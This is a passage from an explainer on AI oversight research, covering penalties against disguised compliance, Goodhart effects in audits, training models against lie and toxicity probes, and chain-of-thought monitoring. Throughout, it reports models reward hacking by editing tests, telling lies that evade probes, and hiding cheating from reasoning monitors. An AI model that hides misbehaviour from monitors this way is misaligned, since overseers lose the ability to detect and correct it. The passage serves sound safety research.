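| 20% | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| 30% | None |

Lo and Zhao use a single error rate, but misses and false alarms have different effects. Only false alarms affect the upper bound on the penalty, because only they penalize compliant copies. If inspectors miss 30% of self-directed copies but wrongly flag just 2% of compliant ones, any penalty above about 0.15 favors compliance. If the two rates are reversed, only penalties between about 0.14 and 0.19 favor it. A developer who wants to penalize harshly therefore has more reason to worry about false alarms than about misses, at least in this model.

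Selection for display is also slow here. At a penalty of 0.9, display copies grow less than 4% faster per round than compliant ones, so the ratio of display to compliant copies takes about 19 rounds to double. Lo and Zhao assume a round lasts between three months and a year, so doubling would take roughly 5 to 19 years. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody has measured the costs used to calculate them.

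Even a well-chosen penalty works only while humans apply it. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, compliance reduces growth by 5%, and humans stop favoring compliant copies once controls end. After 50 rounds, the ratio of compliant to self-directed copies has fallen to about 8% of its earlier value. If copies that only displayed compliance had won while the controls were in place, the change would be more abrupt, because the population would have been self-directed all along.

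### What if inspectors sometimes catch a disguise?

The upper bound depends heavily on the assumption that inspectors never catch display copies. Suppose instead that they catch a fraction *q* of them. The growth factor for display becomes m × (1 − c_D)(1 − qπ), and with Lo and Zhao's numbers, compliance beats display when

π × (0.09 − 0.85q) < 0.05

If inspectors catch 2% of disguised copies, the upper bound on penalties that favor compliance rises from 0.56 to 0.68. If they catch more than about 4.7%, even the maximum penalty of 1 favors compliance. Escape can't take over either, because at a cost of 0.20 it always grows more slowly than compliance.

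So in this example, harsh penalties backfire only if inspectors flag fewer than 5% of disguised copies, compared with 10% of honest ones. That gap would be strange in a single inspection of unselected models. It is more plausible after many rounds of the same inspection, because each round favors the disguises that pass most easily, while honest models have not been selected for looking honest. Changing the inspection, or catching even a few disguises by other means, could therefore matter a great deal.

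Other assumptions are open to question. The effort needed to hide is fixed, but a more capable model might need less. All four types are present from the start, whereas a real disguise has to arise before selection can favor it. The inspectors make mistakes at random, but real detectors tend to repeat the same mistakes, so selection can favor behaviors that exploit them.

### Do harsh penalties backfire in practice?

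Economists have studied a similar problem in law enforcement. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) shows that the highest possible fine is not necessarily best when offenders can spend money to avoid getting caught, even though a very large fine might deter people when few offenders are caught.

A laboratory experiment gives some reason to doubt that higher fines reduce concealment. In *The excess burden of tax evasion* (Bayer and Sutter, 2004), some participants played taxpayers and others played the tax authority. Taxpayers who hid income could pay to conceal it, and the authority could pay to look for it. The tax rate was 25% or 40%, and anyone caught owed the tax plus a surcharge of 25% or 100% of the tax evaded. Higher tax rates led to more evasion and more spending on concealment and detection, while higher fines had no significant effect on any of these. The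 potential gain from cheating therefore mattered more than the potential loss, although much larger fines might have changed the result. Many participants also declared their income honestly even when cheating would have paid better on average. Bayer and Sutter attribute this to moral constraints, which need not apply to selection among AI models.

At the other extreme, a weak penalty may be worse than none. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested how often AI agents followed a rule when told different things about enforcement. When the rule was phrased as information rather than a command, mentioning a low penalty reduced compliance in half of the models. Kimi's rate fell from 93% to 40%, and DeepSeek's from 71% to 20%. The paper's explanation is that naming a penalty makes agents treat the rule as a trade-off rather than a prohibition. But the experiment only told agents about a penalty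 and didn't use one to train or select them.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested penalties in actual training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests used to grade its answers. The model lost reward when a monitor, either a probe or a larger language model acting as a judge, flagged this cheating. They ran each setup ten times with the training data in different orders and checked the results against the true record of which answers involved cheating.

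Light or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop the cheating. Stronger penalties suppressed it more effectively, but with probes, evasion also increased somewhat as the penalty came to dominate the reward. Under the harshest penalty, 40% of runs collapsed, meaning the share of correct answers fell below half the original model's share. This broadly fits the idea that a penalty can be too weak or too strong, although the correlation between the penalty's dominance and evasion was fairly weak (0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1).

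The same experiments show why random mistakes are a poor stand-in for real ones. Wong and colleagues created artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time worked as well as, or better than, real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Random mistakes give training no pattern to exploit. The error rates in Lo and Zhao's formulas therefore probably make a real detector look safer than it is.

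### Does the task still reward the fault?

Whether a model corrects a fault or hides it also depends on what else training rewards. Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah (2026) propose a way to predict the outcome before training begins. They sort pairs of rewards, one for a model's final output and one for its chain of thought, into three groups.

Two rewards are aligned if the reasoning that helps the model earn one also helps it earn the other. For example, a developer might reward both correct answers to arithmetic problems and writing out each step. The rewards are orthogonal if they have little to do with each other, as when the developer rewards correct answers and British spelling. They conflict if earning one takes reasoning that the other penalizes, as when cheating is the best way to pass the tests but the model loses reward whenever its reasoning mentions cheating.

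The framework predicts that aligned rewards make a model's reasoning more useful to a monitor, orthogonal rewards leave it about as useful as before, and in-conflict rewards make it less useful. OpenAI's experiment with penalties on written reasoning, where strong pressure led to concealment, is an example of conflict. Kaufmann and colleagues also found that in-conflict rewards were harder to optimize, so conflict doesn't guarantee concealment, because training may fail to increase both rewards.

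Wong and colleagues trained their model without written reasoning, but the same question applies to their programming problems: does the model need to cheat to earn a high reward? An answer that passed the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. Suppose the penalty is also 3 points and the monitor is right 90% of the time. Cheating then earns an average of

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

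The model could honestly solve about 35% of the problems at the point when cheating usually took hold, so an honest attempt earned

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

These match the figures that Wong and colleagues report. The arithmetic also leads to a simple rule. When the penalty equals the reward for passing, honest attempts earn more than cheating if

true positive rate − false positive rate > 1 − share of problems solved honestly

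If a model solves 35% of its problems, the monitor's true positive rate must be at least 65 percentage points above its false positive rate for honest work to earn as much reward as cheating. The required gap is 80 points for a model that solves 20% and 51 points for one that solves 49%. A better monitor and an easier task can therefore partly substitute for each other. Doubling the penalty halves the required gap, which makes harsh penalties tempting. But this rule assumes that the monitor catches cheating at a steady rate. If training makes the monitor miss more cheating, its actual gap shrinks, and cheating can again earn more reward than honest work.

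This may also explain why Wong and colleagues advise setting monitors to flag more cases, even if that means more false alarms, which seems to contradict the earlier point about them. In their experiments, the monitors often missed cheating, so catching more of it could be worth some extra false alarms. In Lo and Zhao's example, inspectors already catch 90% of open self-direction, and the remaining problem is the damage false alarms do to honest copies.

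Making the problems easier reduced cheating even without a monitor. Every run ended in cheating on the hardest set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, but only 60% did on the easiest, where it initially solved 49%. Cheating still earned more reward than honest work on the easy set, so the incentive alone can't explain the difference. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent correct answers give training something else to reinforce. Doubling the length of training on the easy set changed the results little.

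Large rewards create the opposite problem, because they can outweigh any fixed penalty. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that uses fixed weights to compare the value of completing a task with the value of obeying a rule of conduct. The probability that the agent chooses the task is a logistic function of the weighted scores, so it follows an S-shaped curve. If obeying the rule is worth 5 points, the agent breaks it about 5% of the time when the task is worth 2 points, half the time when the task is worth 5, and more than 99% of the time when the task is worth 10.

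One response is to forbid certain actions outright, so that no reward can outweigh the rule. Brennan and colleagues find that this can prevent a violation that a learned tradeoff would allow, but that it does harm when the rule is mistaken. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) raises the more basic objection that training penalizes only the violations someone notices, so giving a rule absolute priority still teaches a model to avoid noticed violations. The paper compares this to drivers who slow down for a speed camera and then speed up again. The objection is strongest when a model can tell whether anyone is watching. If it can't, behaving well everywhere may be the easiest way to avoid getting caught.

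### How much can a high score mislead?

Selecting hard on a score can also go wrong because of ordinary errors, even without disguise. Suppose each candidate's audit score equals its true quality plus some error. The result El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half the candidates are sound, with a true quality of 1, and half are faulty, with a true quality of 0. The table shows the chance that a candidate with a given score is sound, under four assumptions about the error.

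| Type of error | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (large errors are extremely rare) | 62% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Laplace (each extra point of error is less likely by the same factor) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed (large errors are unusual but not extremely rare) | 64% | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| Normal, but twice as spread out for faulty candidates | 69% | 45% | 1.5% | Almost 0% |

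With normal errors (standard deviation 1), a higher score is always stronger evidence that a candidate is sound. With Laplace errors (scale 1), a score above 1 is no stronger evidence than a score of 1. With heavy-tailed errors (Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), a very high score is more likely to come from a large error, and the chance that the candidate is sound falls back toward 50%, its value without an audit.

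The last row is the most worrying for audits. If faulty candidates have more variable scores, perhaps because some happen to suit the test unusually well, the highest scorers are almost all faulty. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result, in which selecting hard enough on the score can do worse than choosing at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which errors depend on true quality and a thinner tail makes true quality fall faster, so a thin tail isn't always safe when the two are related.

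Selecting the top scorers can backfire even when scores correlate strongly with quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than roughly the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. Choosing only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose test underestimated how strongly recommendations change users' tastes. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true performance, but out of 100,000 versions, the one that did best on the test scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539.

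The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point during training, doesn't reliably prevent the model from earning a high reward without becoming more useful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty and still be no more useful than it was before training. When the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful.

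Some evidence from actual scoring systems is encouraging. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of several reward models, which are models trained to score other models' answers, and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Gui and colleagues studied best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks. Answers in the top eighth of scores were less accurate than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all on the same programming task. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was about 6 percentage points lower at N = 32.

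Those tests measured how well reward models recognize correct answers, though, and an auditor looking for deception may face a different distribution of errors. Gui and colleagues also show that testing a score on a sample of one size can't rule out problems at larger sizes. A score may work well for choosing the best of 32 candidates but fail for choosing the best of 10,000. Training tries a very large number of responses, so it puts much more pressure on a score than a typical accuracy test does.

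### What favors improvement

Inspection produces real improvement when hiding a fault is harder than fixing it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) studies people who change their behavior to get a better decision from an algorithm. It defines a classifier as encouraging improvement if people's responses to it make the true outcome better on average, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. The paper shows that even a classifier that looks only at side effects, which can be easier to fake than causes, can encourage improvement if the easiest way to change the side effects is to change the cause. By the same logic, a probe that detects a by-product of deception could make a model more honest if the easiest way for training to remove the by-product is to make the model honest.

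The model must also be able to earn enough reward without the fault. *RLVP* (2026), a study of penalties in AI training, recommends keeping the penalty smaller than the main learning signal and rewarding the right action as well as penalizing the wrong one. Its full method also starts the model off with examples of compliant behavior and reduces the penalty over time. Only this combination consistently achieved high task success with almost no violations. The method penalizes specific actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command, which leaves little room for false alarms or disguise. It is harder to apply to faults such as an intention to deceive, which no program can check for in the same way.

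The detector has to stay accurate as the model changes, and its accuracy before training can be a poor guide to whether it will. Wong and colleagues compared several language models as judges. All did about equally well on a fixed test, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. The model trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4% of programming problems honestly, compared with 12.7% when trained with the judge used in most of the experiments.

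Wong and colleagues then combined a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers and easier problems in two new settings. In one, a medical chatbot could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The improved setup reduced such agreement to about the level of a model trained without that incentive, and the chatbot's answers stayed as accurate as before. In the other, a model could earn reward by adding invented details to short biographies. A basic judge made no difference, but the improved setup cut the rate of such answers by about 86 percentage points. The researchers could tell that these improvements were real because they could check the answers independently of the judge. But they knew in advance which fault to look for, and they tested only one small model.

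## What happens when a model is trained against a probe?

Training against a probe can make a model more honest, or it can produce a model that lies constantly without setting off the probe. Researchers have seen both results in one experiment just by changing how many lies the probe catches. Some people argue that developers should never train on the output of such tools, but doing so is appealing because a probe takes very little compute to run and may catch a lie that would convince a person reading the answer.

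### How a probe's score enters training

Most of these studies use linear probes. For each labeled example, the activations at one layer form a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

*w* is the list of weights, *w · h* is the weighted sum, and *b* is a constant. When *w · h + b* is 0, the probability is 50%, and when it is 3, the probability is about 95%. Fitting the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that bring these probabilities as close as possible to the labels.

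Training a probe to detect lies doesn't take much data. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) fitted a probe to the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with about 3,250 labeled examples. Its AUC was 0.993. The probe caught most lies while wrongly flagging 0.1% of truthful answers, but catching more than 99% of lies meant wrongly flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

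Developers can use the score in training in several ways. The most direct is to add it to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × probe score

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probe is a simple formula, the training algorithm can calculate how each of the model's weights affects the score, and adjust the weights to lower it.

In reinforcement learning, developers can instead subtract the score from the reward, as Wong and colleagues did with their programming problems. Training then makes low-scoring answers more likely, but it doesn't calculate how to change the activations to lower the score of a given answer.

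Developers can also keep the probe out of the training loop and use it only to label data. Many models learn from preference data, which is pairs of answers with a label showing which is better. The probe can influence those labels, and the model then learns from the labels alone.

### An experiment in which undetected lies paid best

Cundy and Gleave studied the use of a probe to decide who labels a model's answers. They imagined a developer with cheap labelers, who believe plausible lies and prefer them to the truth, and expensive labelers, who recognize lies and prefer the truth. The developer sends an answer to an expensive labeler only if the probe flags it. Cundy and Gleave call this method SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors).

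The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains background facts and a question for an AI assistant, along with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive answer denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the earlier text directly contradicts it, which leaves little room to dispute which answers are lies.

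An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth earned 1, and a detected lie earned −1. Simulated labelers then picked the better answer in each pair, with some randomness:

P(truth preferred) = e^R(truth) / (e^R(truth) + e^R(lie))

where *R* is the reward. The labelers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time.

These rewards don't favor lying in general. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a typical lie earns an average of

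2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

which is less than the truth earns whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. At a true positive rate of 70%, the average lie earns −0.1. A model can therefore gain from lying to a reasonably good detector only if it tells lies that the detector is unusually likely to miss. The experiment was in effect a test of whether training would find the detector's blind spot.

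Cundy and Gleave mostly used Llama 3.1 8B, along with smaller models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, which gave them a reference model for the KL penalty. They then continued training with one of two methods:

- GRPO (group relative preference optimization) is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it writes itself. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the labeled pairs scored them. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.
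- DPO (direct preference optimization) is off-policy here. The model learned directly from the pairs in the dataset and wrote no answers of its own during training.

Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive. It agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

With GRPO, models were mostly honest when the detector's true positive rate was above 90%. When it was below about 75%, more than 85% of the model's answers were lies, and nearly all of them got past the detector used in training. The threshold is uncertain, since the paper also puts it at 70% in one place and 60% in another. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse, and it stayed under 25% for realistic detectors.

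The table compares three of the trained models. The third column uses the formula above to show how often the labels favored the lie.

| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Pairs in which labels favored the lie | Model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The model in the second row lied far more often than its labels favored lying. The model in the first row lied less often than the original Llama 3.1 8B, which lied in 22% of its answers.

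The strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to where it started, also made a large difference when the detector caught only about 68% of lies. A weak penalty led to a model whose answers were about 90% undetected lies, while a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. The penalty's strength mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies. Developers can therefore make up for a weaker detector with a stronger penalty, but only if the model started out honest.

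### Why exploration matters

A model that writes its own answers will occasionally tell a lie that the detector misses. With GRPO, that answer gets a higher reward than the truthful ones sampled with it, so training makes similar answers more common in later batches. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs went through 150,000 answers, so this had many chances to happen.

DPO lacks this feedback. Its dataset contains one lie and one truthful answer to each question, with no information about how a slightly different lie would have fared. Cundy and Gleave think this makes it hard for the model to learn what distinguishes undetected lies from detected ones, so it mostly learns how often the labels favor lies overall. Most of the selection in DPO therefore stops once the labels are in place.

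The reward model matters too, because the GRPO-trained model can exploit the detector's mistakes only if the reward model has learned to favor them. A better detector leaves fewer undetected lies in the reward model's training data. Cundy and Gleave also tried a reward model trained on the exact rewards rather than only on preferences. With the ordinary reward model, the trained models became honest once the detector caught about 60% of lies, but with the one trained on exact rewards, the detector had to catch about 75%. Improving the reward model could therefore make a given detector less safe to use.

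Even the models that evaded the detector didn't score as entirely honest. Nearly all the answers from the GRPO model in the second row of the table scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored much higher than truthful answers normally do. An auditor could have flagged many of these lies by lowering the threshold, though this would also have caused more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would work less well on the DPO model, because 85% of its answers were truthful and many of the extra flags would be wrong. Cundy and Gleave also recommend checking the trained model with a held-out detector.

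### Can probes still detect the fault afterwards?

Cundy and Gleave measured detection by running each answer through the original model, so training did not affect the activations. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether a probe still works on the trained model itself. They used Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters that had not yet had safety training. They asked it to respond to toxic online comments and tried to make its responses less toxic.

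Wehner and Fritz fitted each probe on 500 responses, which a separate text classifier had labeled as toxic or not. The model then wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. For each comment, a probe picked the least toxic response as preferred and the most toxic as rejected, and they trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they ran the same training with the text classifier picking the pairs.

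They then tested three kinds of probe on the trained model. Training probes were the ones used to pick the preference pairs. Held-out probes were fitted before training but not used in it. Retrained probes were fitted to the trained model's activations. The table shows each kind's AUC for separating toxic responses from harmless ones.

| What picked the preferred responses | Toxic responses (23% before training) | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
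|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity fell in every case, and probes worked better on the models trained with probe scores than on the model trained with the text classifier. Most people would expect the opposite. Wehner and Fritz suggest, but didn't test, that learning from probe-based preferences favors keeping the internal differences that the probes detect.

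The training probes may also have kept working because they scored the responses before training began, so changing the activations during training could not lower any score. This would not explain why training with the text classifier greatly reduced the accuracy of probes that were not used in that training. That result shows that a probe can lose accuracy even when nobody has trained against it, so a failing probe is not proof of evasion.

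Wehner and Fritz also tried adding the probe's score to the loss while training the model on toxic comments. Toxicity rose from 22% to 38% without this penalty and to 35% with it, so the penalty barely improved the model's behavior. It also slightly weakened the single probe used in training, which had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for similar probes after training without the penalty. Retrained probes reached 0.973.

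These results come from one run per setup, and the measurements are noisy. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 15% is only four responses. They conclude that retraining consistently restores accuracy, but the retrained probes did worse than the held-out ones after training with the text classifier. This is odd because a probe fitted to the current model should usually do better. Toxicity is also easy to see in a model's output, so developers don't need a probe to find it. The results don't show whether the same would hold for deception, which can be invisible in the text.

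### Newer attempts to train with probes

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, have since compared direct penalties with rewards more carefully in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine numbers to reach a target, which was in a file the model had been told not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct solutions however the model found them, and within ten updates the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100%.

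Adding a probe's score to the training nearly eliminated this cheating, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. The model behaved much the same whether the score worked only as a reward or training could also adjust the activations to lower it. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when training could adjust the activations, where guessing would give 50%, but stayed between 87% and 90% when it could not. A newly fitted probe reached 97% or 98% in every case.

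The original probe became almost useless on a model that had stopped cheating. Fel and colleagues knew it had stopped because they could check which files it opened. An auditor with only the original probe could not have distinguished this model from one that had learned to cheat undetected.

The problems also gave the model an easy way to succeed honestly. It could learn that the right target was always the lowest number in the range of possible targets given in the prompt. That may have made cheating easier to suppress, but the improvement carried over to chess puzzles the model had never trained on, where it opened a forbidden solution file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% for the original model.

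*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a method that adds the probe's score directly to the loss but updates the probe after every change to the model, using the same labeled examples each time. When the researchers left the probe unchanged, the penalty fell to zero, but the model still complied with many harmful requests. Harmful compliance fell sharply when they kept updating the probe.

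The same method made Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. On a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes still detected dishonesty almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99. The test used only 100 prompts, and the researchers also used it to choose which stage of training to analyze, so the measured gain may be somewhat too large.

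A better score didn't always mean better answers, because a probe for harmfulness doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. After training against harmfulness, the models almost never refused a harmful request outright. Instead, they often treated it as harmless, and many answers were garbled. After the honesty training, the model's answers stayed coherent. Fel and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used a harmfulness score as the only reward. Harmful answers nearly disappeared, but the models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, and with much longer training their answers turned into moralizing or repeated refusals.

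Probes can also reward accuracy. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used them in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check claims on the web, and trained probes to predict its verdicts. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in Gemma 3 12B's answers. Gemma then had to defend, withdraw or correct each one, and other probes rewarded good withdrawals and corrections.

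The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but training accounted for only 10 percentage points of that, measured when the model answered without help. The other 48 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 points, and 35 came from the rest of the answer becoming more careful as a result. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't reduce hallucinations by saying less.

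Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. That difference gives developers a strong incentive to use probes, even if probes are somewhat less reliable.

Prasad and colleagues calculated the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, so changes to the trained model's activations could not affect the rewards. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original, which suggests that learning to correct mistakes was easier in this case than fooling the probes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training could change that.

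### Do these results extend to frontier models?

Most of these experiments used models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The largest test, in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated Cundy and Gleave's experiment on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. The same KL penalty lets some models drift further than others, so the researchers adjusted it during training to keep the drift about the same for every model.

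When the detector used for labeling caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of all answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest, which is still too many to trust the model. A more sensitive detector might have caught some of that 14%, because the evaluation used a stricter threshold for flagging a lie than the labeling did.

Results improved with model size, although Cundy and Gleave had worried that larger reward models would learn faster which lies escape detection. With weaker detectors, the larger reward models did favor undetected lies more strongly. But the larger models were also less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and the KL penalty kept them near that starting point. The trend is most convincing for detectors that catch at least 80% of lies, and the study includes few runs at the largest size.

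A more immediate obstacle is that the probe needs training examples similar to the answers it will judge. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that a probe fitted on DolusChat and set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Probes fitted on other collections of lies wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% of Llama's truthful answers and, with one of those collections, 43% to 67% of Qwen's. At that rate, the developer would have to pay experts to check about half of all truthful answers.

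Good examples may be hardest to find for the lies that matter most. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that many models built for testing lie detectors don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. They trained 13 reasoning models to lie and confirmed what the models believed by reading their written reasoning. Probes detected these lies much less well than lies that models were prompted to tell. Cundy and Gleave's results changed sharply with the true positive rate, so a probe that looks excellent on prompted lies could be too weak to train with.

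Frontier training may also put more pressure on a probe. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak KL penalties, and a strong penalty kept models honest when the detector was mediocre. The scaling study allowed about twice as much drift as the developers of the open model Olmo 3 reported for their final run, so by that standard the pressure was not unusually low. But the study used the probe only for labeling and tested no reasoning models.

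There is little public evidence from full-scale training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a cycle in which developers intervene during training and then check that the unwanted capability is gone and doesn't return. It reports that no published system runs the whole cycle at scale. Some developers may already train on probe scores without publishing it.

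## What happens when a model's written reasoning is graded?

A model's chain of thought often reveals cheating that its actions don't, so developers may want to penalize a model whenever its reasoning looks bad. In the first experiment on this, at OpenAI, the penalty reduced cheating, but the monitor reading the chain of thought missed nearly all the cheating that remained. Researchers have since found that reasoning can become less revealing even when nobody grades it. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally graded some of their models' reasoning.

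### What the reasoning revealed

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) monitored what was then OpenAI's most advanced model while it trained on programming tasks. The model had to add features to existing code so that a set of automated tests passed. It found two tricks that worked on almost any task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests. Both earned full reward, so the model soon used them in nearly every kind of task.

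The researchers used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to look for cheating. One version of this monitor saw only the monitored model's actions and final answers, while the other also saw its reasoning. Once the researchers knew about the two tricks, they could find them with a simple text search and check the monitors against the results.

| What the monitor saw | Ending early: share caught | Skipping tests: share caught | Both tricks: share caught | Flags that matched one of the tricks |
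|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and answers | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, answers and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Reading the reasoning cut the share of missed cheating from 40% to 5%. The last column understates both monitors' precision because they checked for any kind of cheating, while the text search detected only these two kinds.

Models can learn to write down plans to cheat because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning leads to a high reward, and because they first learned to write from human text, in which people who plan to skip the tests often go on to skip them. Leaving the plan out does not increase the reward as long as the reward depends only on the result.

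The 95% figure applies to two blatant tricks the researchers already knew about. The monitor also caught subtler ones, such as placeholder code on tasks with weak tests, and the researchers found few that it missed. But they describe that impression as anecdotal, and a trick that left no trace in the reasoning would have been hard for them to find too.

### When the verdict became part of the reward

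For their main experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on the same kind of task. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to. An answer counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This let them measure cheating independently of the monitor, which this time read only the reasoning.

With an ordinary reward, the model soon learned to cheat and wrote openly about doing so. By halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case.

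The researchers then changed the reward so that an answer had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The model trained this way solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first one. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, the two rewards were in conflict.

So part of the improvement was real. But a developer who relied only on the monitor would have seen the flags disappear and concluded that the cheating had stopped.

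Cheating was unusually easy to miss in this setup because the monitor could not see the model's actions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such simple cheating escaped notice only for this reason. A monitor that could see the actions would have had a good chance of noticing the edited tests. More complicated cheating may be harder to carry out without writing out the steps, but they expect that protection to weaken as models get better at reasoning without writing it down.

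*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* reports a replication of the effect outside OpenAI's models. In this replication, Qwen3-4B kept cheating undetected on tasks it had never trained on, including a medical test of whether it would agree with a user's mistaken view. The published graphs show the clearest of four runs, so the typical effect may be weaker. If the result holds up, a developer who grades reasoning on programming tasks could lose the ability to monitor it on other tasks.

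### Rejecting answers instead of training on the verdict

A developer can also use the monitor to filter a model's answers instead of using it in training. Baker and colleagues tested this by having each model write up to 32 answers to a task, stopping when the monitor accepted one.

Early in training, the penalized model solved more tasks honestly than the filtered ordinary model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the penalized model's cheating began to rise quickly, while the amount of cheating that got past the ordinary model's filter stayed low. Filtering the penalized model's output made almost no difference, because the monitor accepted nearly everything that model wrote.

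By the middle of training, the ordinary model cheated so much that the filter often rejected all 32 attempts. This is inconvenient, but the developer can see from it that something has gone wrong. The filter doesn't change the model, so the model's next attempt is as easy to monitor as its last.

A filter still selects among answers. Suppose a model cheats on 90% of its attempts, and the monitor catches 95% of the cheating and never flags honest work. Out of 1,000 attempts, the filter accepts 100 honest answers and 45 dishonest ones, so 31% of the accepted answers are dishonest. If the monitor catches 99% of the cheating, this falls to 8%. In both cases, the monitor fails to detect any of the cheating that remains. If the developer then trained a model on the accepted answers, the filter would start to act like a penalty.

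A developer with a reliable record of cheating could train against the monitor and stop before the reasoning became misleading, but developers rarely have such a record outside an experiment like this one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the reasoning ungraded and accepting a "monitorability tax", which means using a somewhat less capable or more expensive model because its reasoning is easier to monitor. If users need to see the reasoning, a separate model can write a presentable summary.

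### How grading answers affects reasoning

Under this advice, developers can still grade a model's answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, shows that grading the answers can also make the reasoning less revealing, in two ways.

The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to write safe-looking answers may make everything it writes look safer. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely to follow, so rewarding that answer reinforces the reasoning too.

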